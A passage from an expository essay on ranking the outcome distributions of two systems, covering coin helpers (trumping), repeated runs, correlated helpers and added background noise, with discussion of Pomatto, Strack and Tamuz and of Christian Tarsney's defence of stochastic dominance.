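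In the earlier guessing game, a player who may name two outcomes wins 75 percent of the time with the first system and 80 percent with the second. With the coin, the player names four pairs, each made up of an outcome and a side of the coin. For the first system, the player can name three outcomes for heads and one for tails, which wins every time on heads and half the time on tails. Since the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the player wins 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent of the time. With a fair coin, the same choice would win only 75 percent of the time.

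Adding the coin works because the game measures it against an even default, counting a pair with heads the same as a pair with tails although heads is more common. If the default instead includes the coin's actual bias, every pair has the same ratio of achieved to default probability as its outcome had without the coin. The relative majorization curves then don't change, and the systems remain incomparable. A helper can close the gap only if it already departs from the default, so the observer has to treat some unrelated order in the world as freely available.

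Running each system three or more times closes the same gap without a coin, because the first system then majorizes the second. Two runs aren't enough, because the four largest probabilities then sum to 0.625 for the first system and 0.64 for the second.

Neither method can rank the two states of the gas. The gathered state has the larger maximum probability, 2/3 against 1/2, which suggests it is more concentrated, but it also has the larger minimum, 1/6 against 0, which suggests it is less concentrated. A helper multiplies both maximums by its own largest probability and both minimums by its smallest, so the conflict remains, as it does under repetition. With three outcomes, every incomparable pair has this conflict, so these methods can help only when there are at least four outcomes.

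Trumping can't be reduced to a short list of scores either. Physicists have characterized it with one function for every real number, and Hack and colleagues prove that no finite family of functions is enough.

A more permissive version lets several helpers start out independent and end up correlated, as long as each one's own distribution stays the same. Hack and colleagues cite a result that with three or more such helpers, the ranking depends only on the number of possible outcomes and the Shannon entropy. The half-and-half gas then ranks above the gathered one, because it has fewer possible outcomes and lower entropy. But the helpers do change, since their joint distribution is different at the end. Ignoring that change gives the same ranking as entropy for a pair that majorization doesn't rank.

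### Background noise

The last method adds the same independent noise to both systems' results. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved in *Stochastic Dominance under Independent Noise* (2020) that if one prospect has a higher average than another, some noise makes the first dominate the second at first order. If the averages are equal and one prospect has a lower variance, some noise makes the lower-variance prospect dominate at second order.

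A1 and A2 show how this works. On the scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 averages 2 and A2 averages 1.98. Let the noise be a whole number, with zero the most likely, and let each step away from zero make it 1.04 times less likely. If *z*(*k*) is the probability that the noise equals *k*, then A1's chance of reaching a total of at least *m* exceeds A2's by

0.5 × *z*(*m* − 3) − 0.49 × *z*(*m* − 2) + 0.01 × *z*(*m* − 1)

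This is positive for every *m* because neighboring values of the noise have such similar probabilities, so A1 dominates. The noise has to be large, with a standard deviation of about 36 on a scale where best and worst are 3 apart. Normal noise wouldn't work however large its standard deviation, because far into its lower tail the probability grows too quickly from one step to the next.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses this effect in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) to defend stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice. Critics often complain that dominance permits too much because it leaves most risky choices unranked. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain about how much exists independently of their choices. If this background uncertainty is wide and has heavy enough tails, dominance often requires the option with the higher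 expected value.

Noise doesn't always make the option with the higher expected value dominant, which Tarsney considers an advantage. Expected value can favor a tiny chance of an enormous prize over a modest certain gain. With the noise above, a gamble with less than a 1 in 26 chance of winning never dominates a certain gain of one unit, however large the prize, so a person may decline the gamble without violating dominance.

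Noise can't be added to a rank, so this method doesn't work with only a ranking of outcomes. It needs numbers that can be meaningfully added, and the result depends on which numbers are chosen. If the outcomes are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the same noise makes A2 dominate A1. Requiring the result to hold on every scale that fits the ranking would close no gaps, because that again amounts to requiring first-order dominance.

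This counts against using noise to measure steering, but not against Tarsney, who assumes a scale of value from the start and asks how people should choose given it. The background noise also has to be real and independent of the systems. A person choosing for the good of the world can't escape such noise, but an observer studying two systems usually tries to remove unrelated influences on the results and has little reason to add more just to get a verdict.
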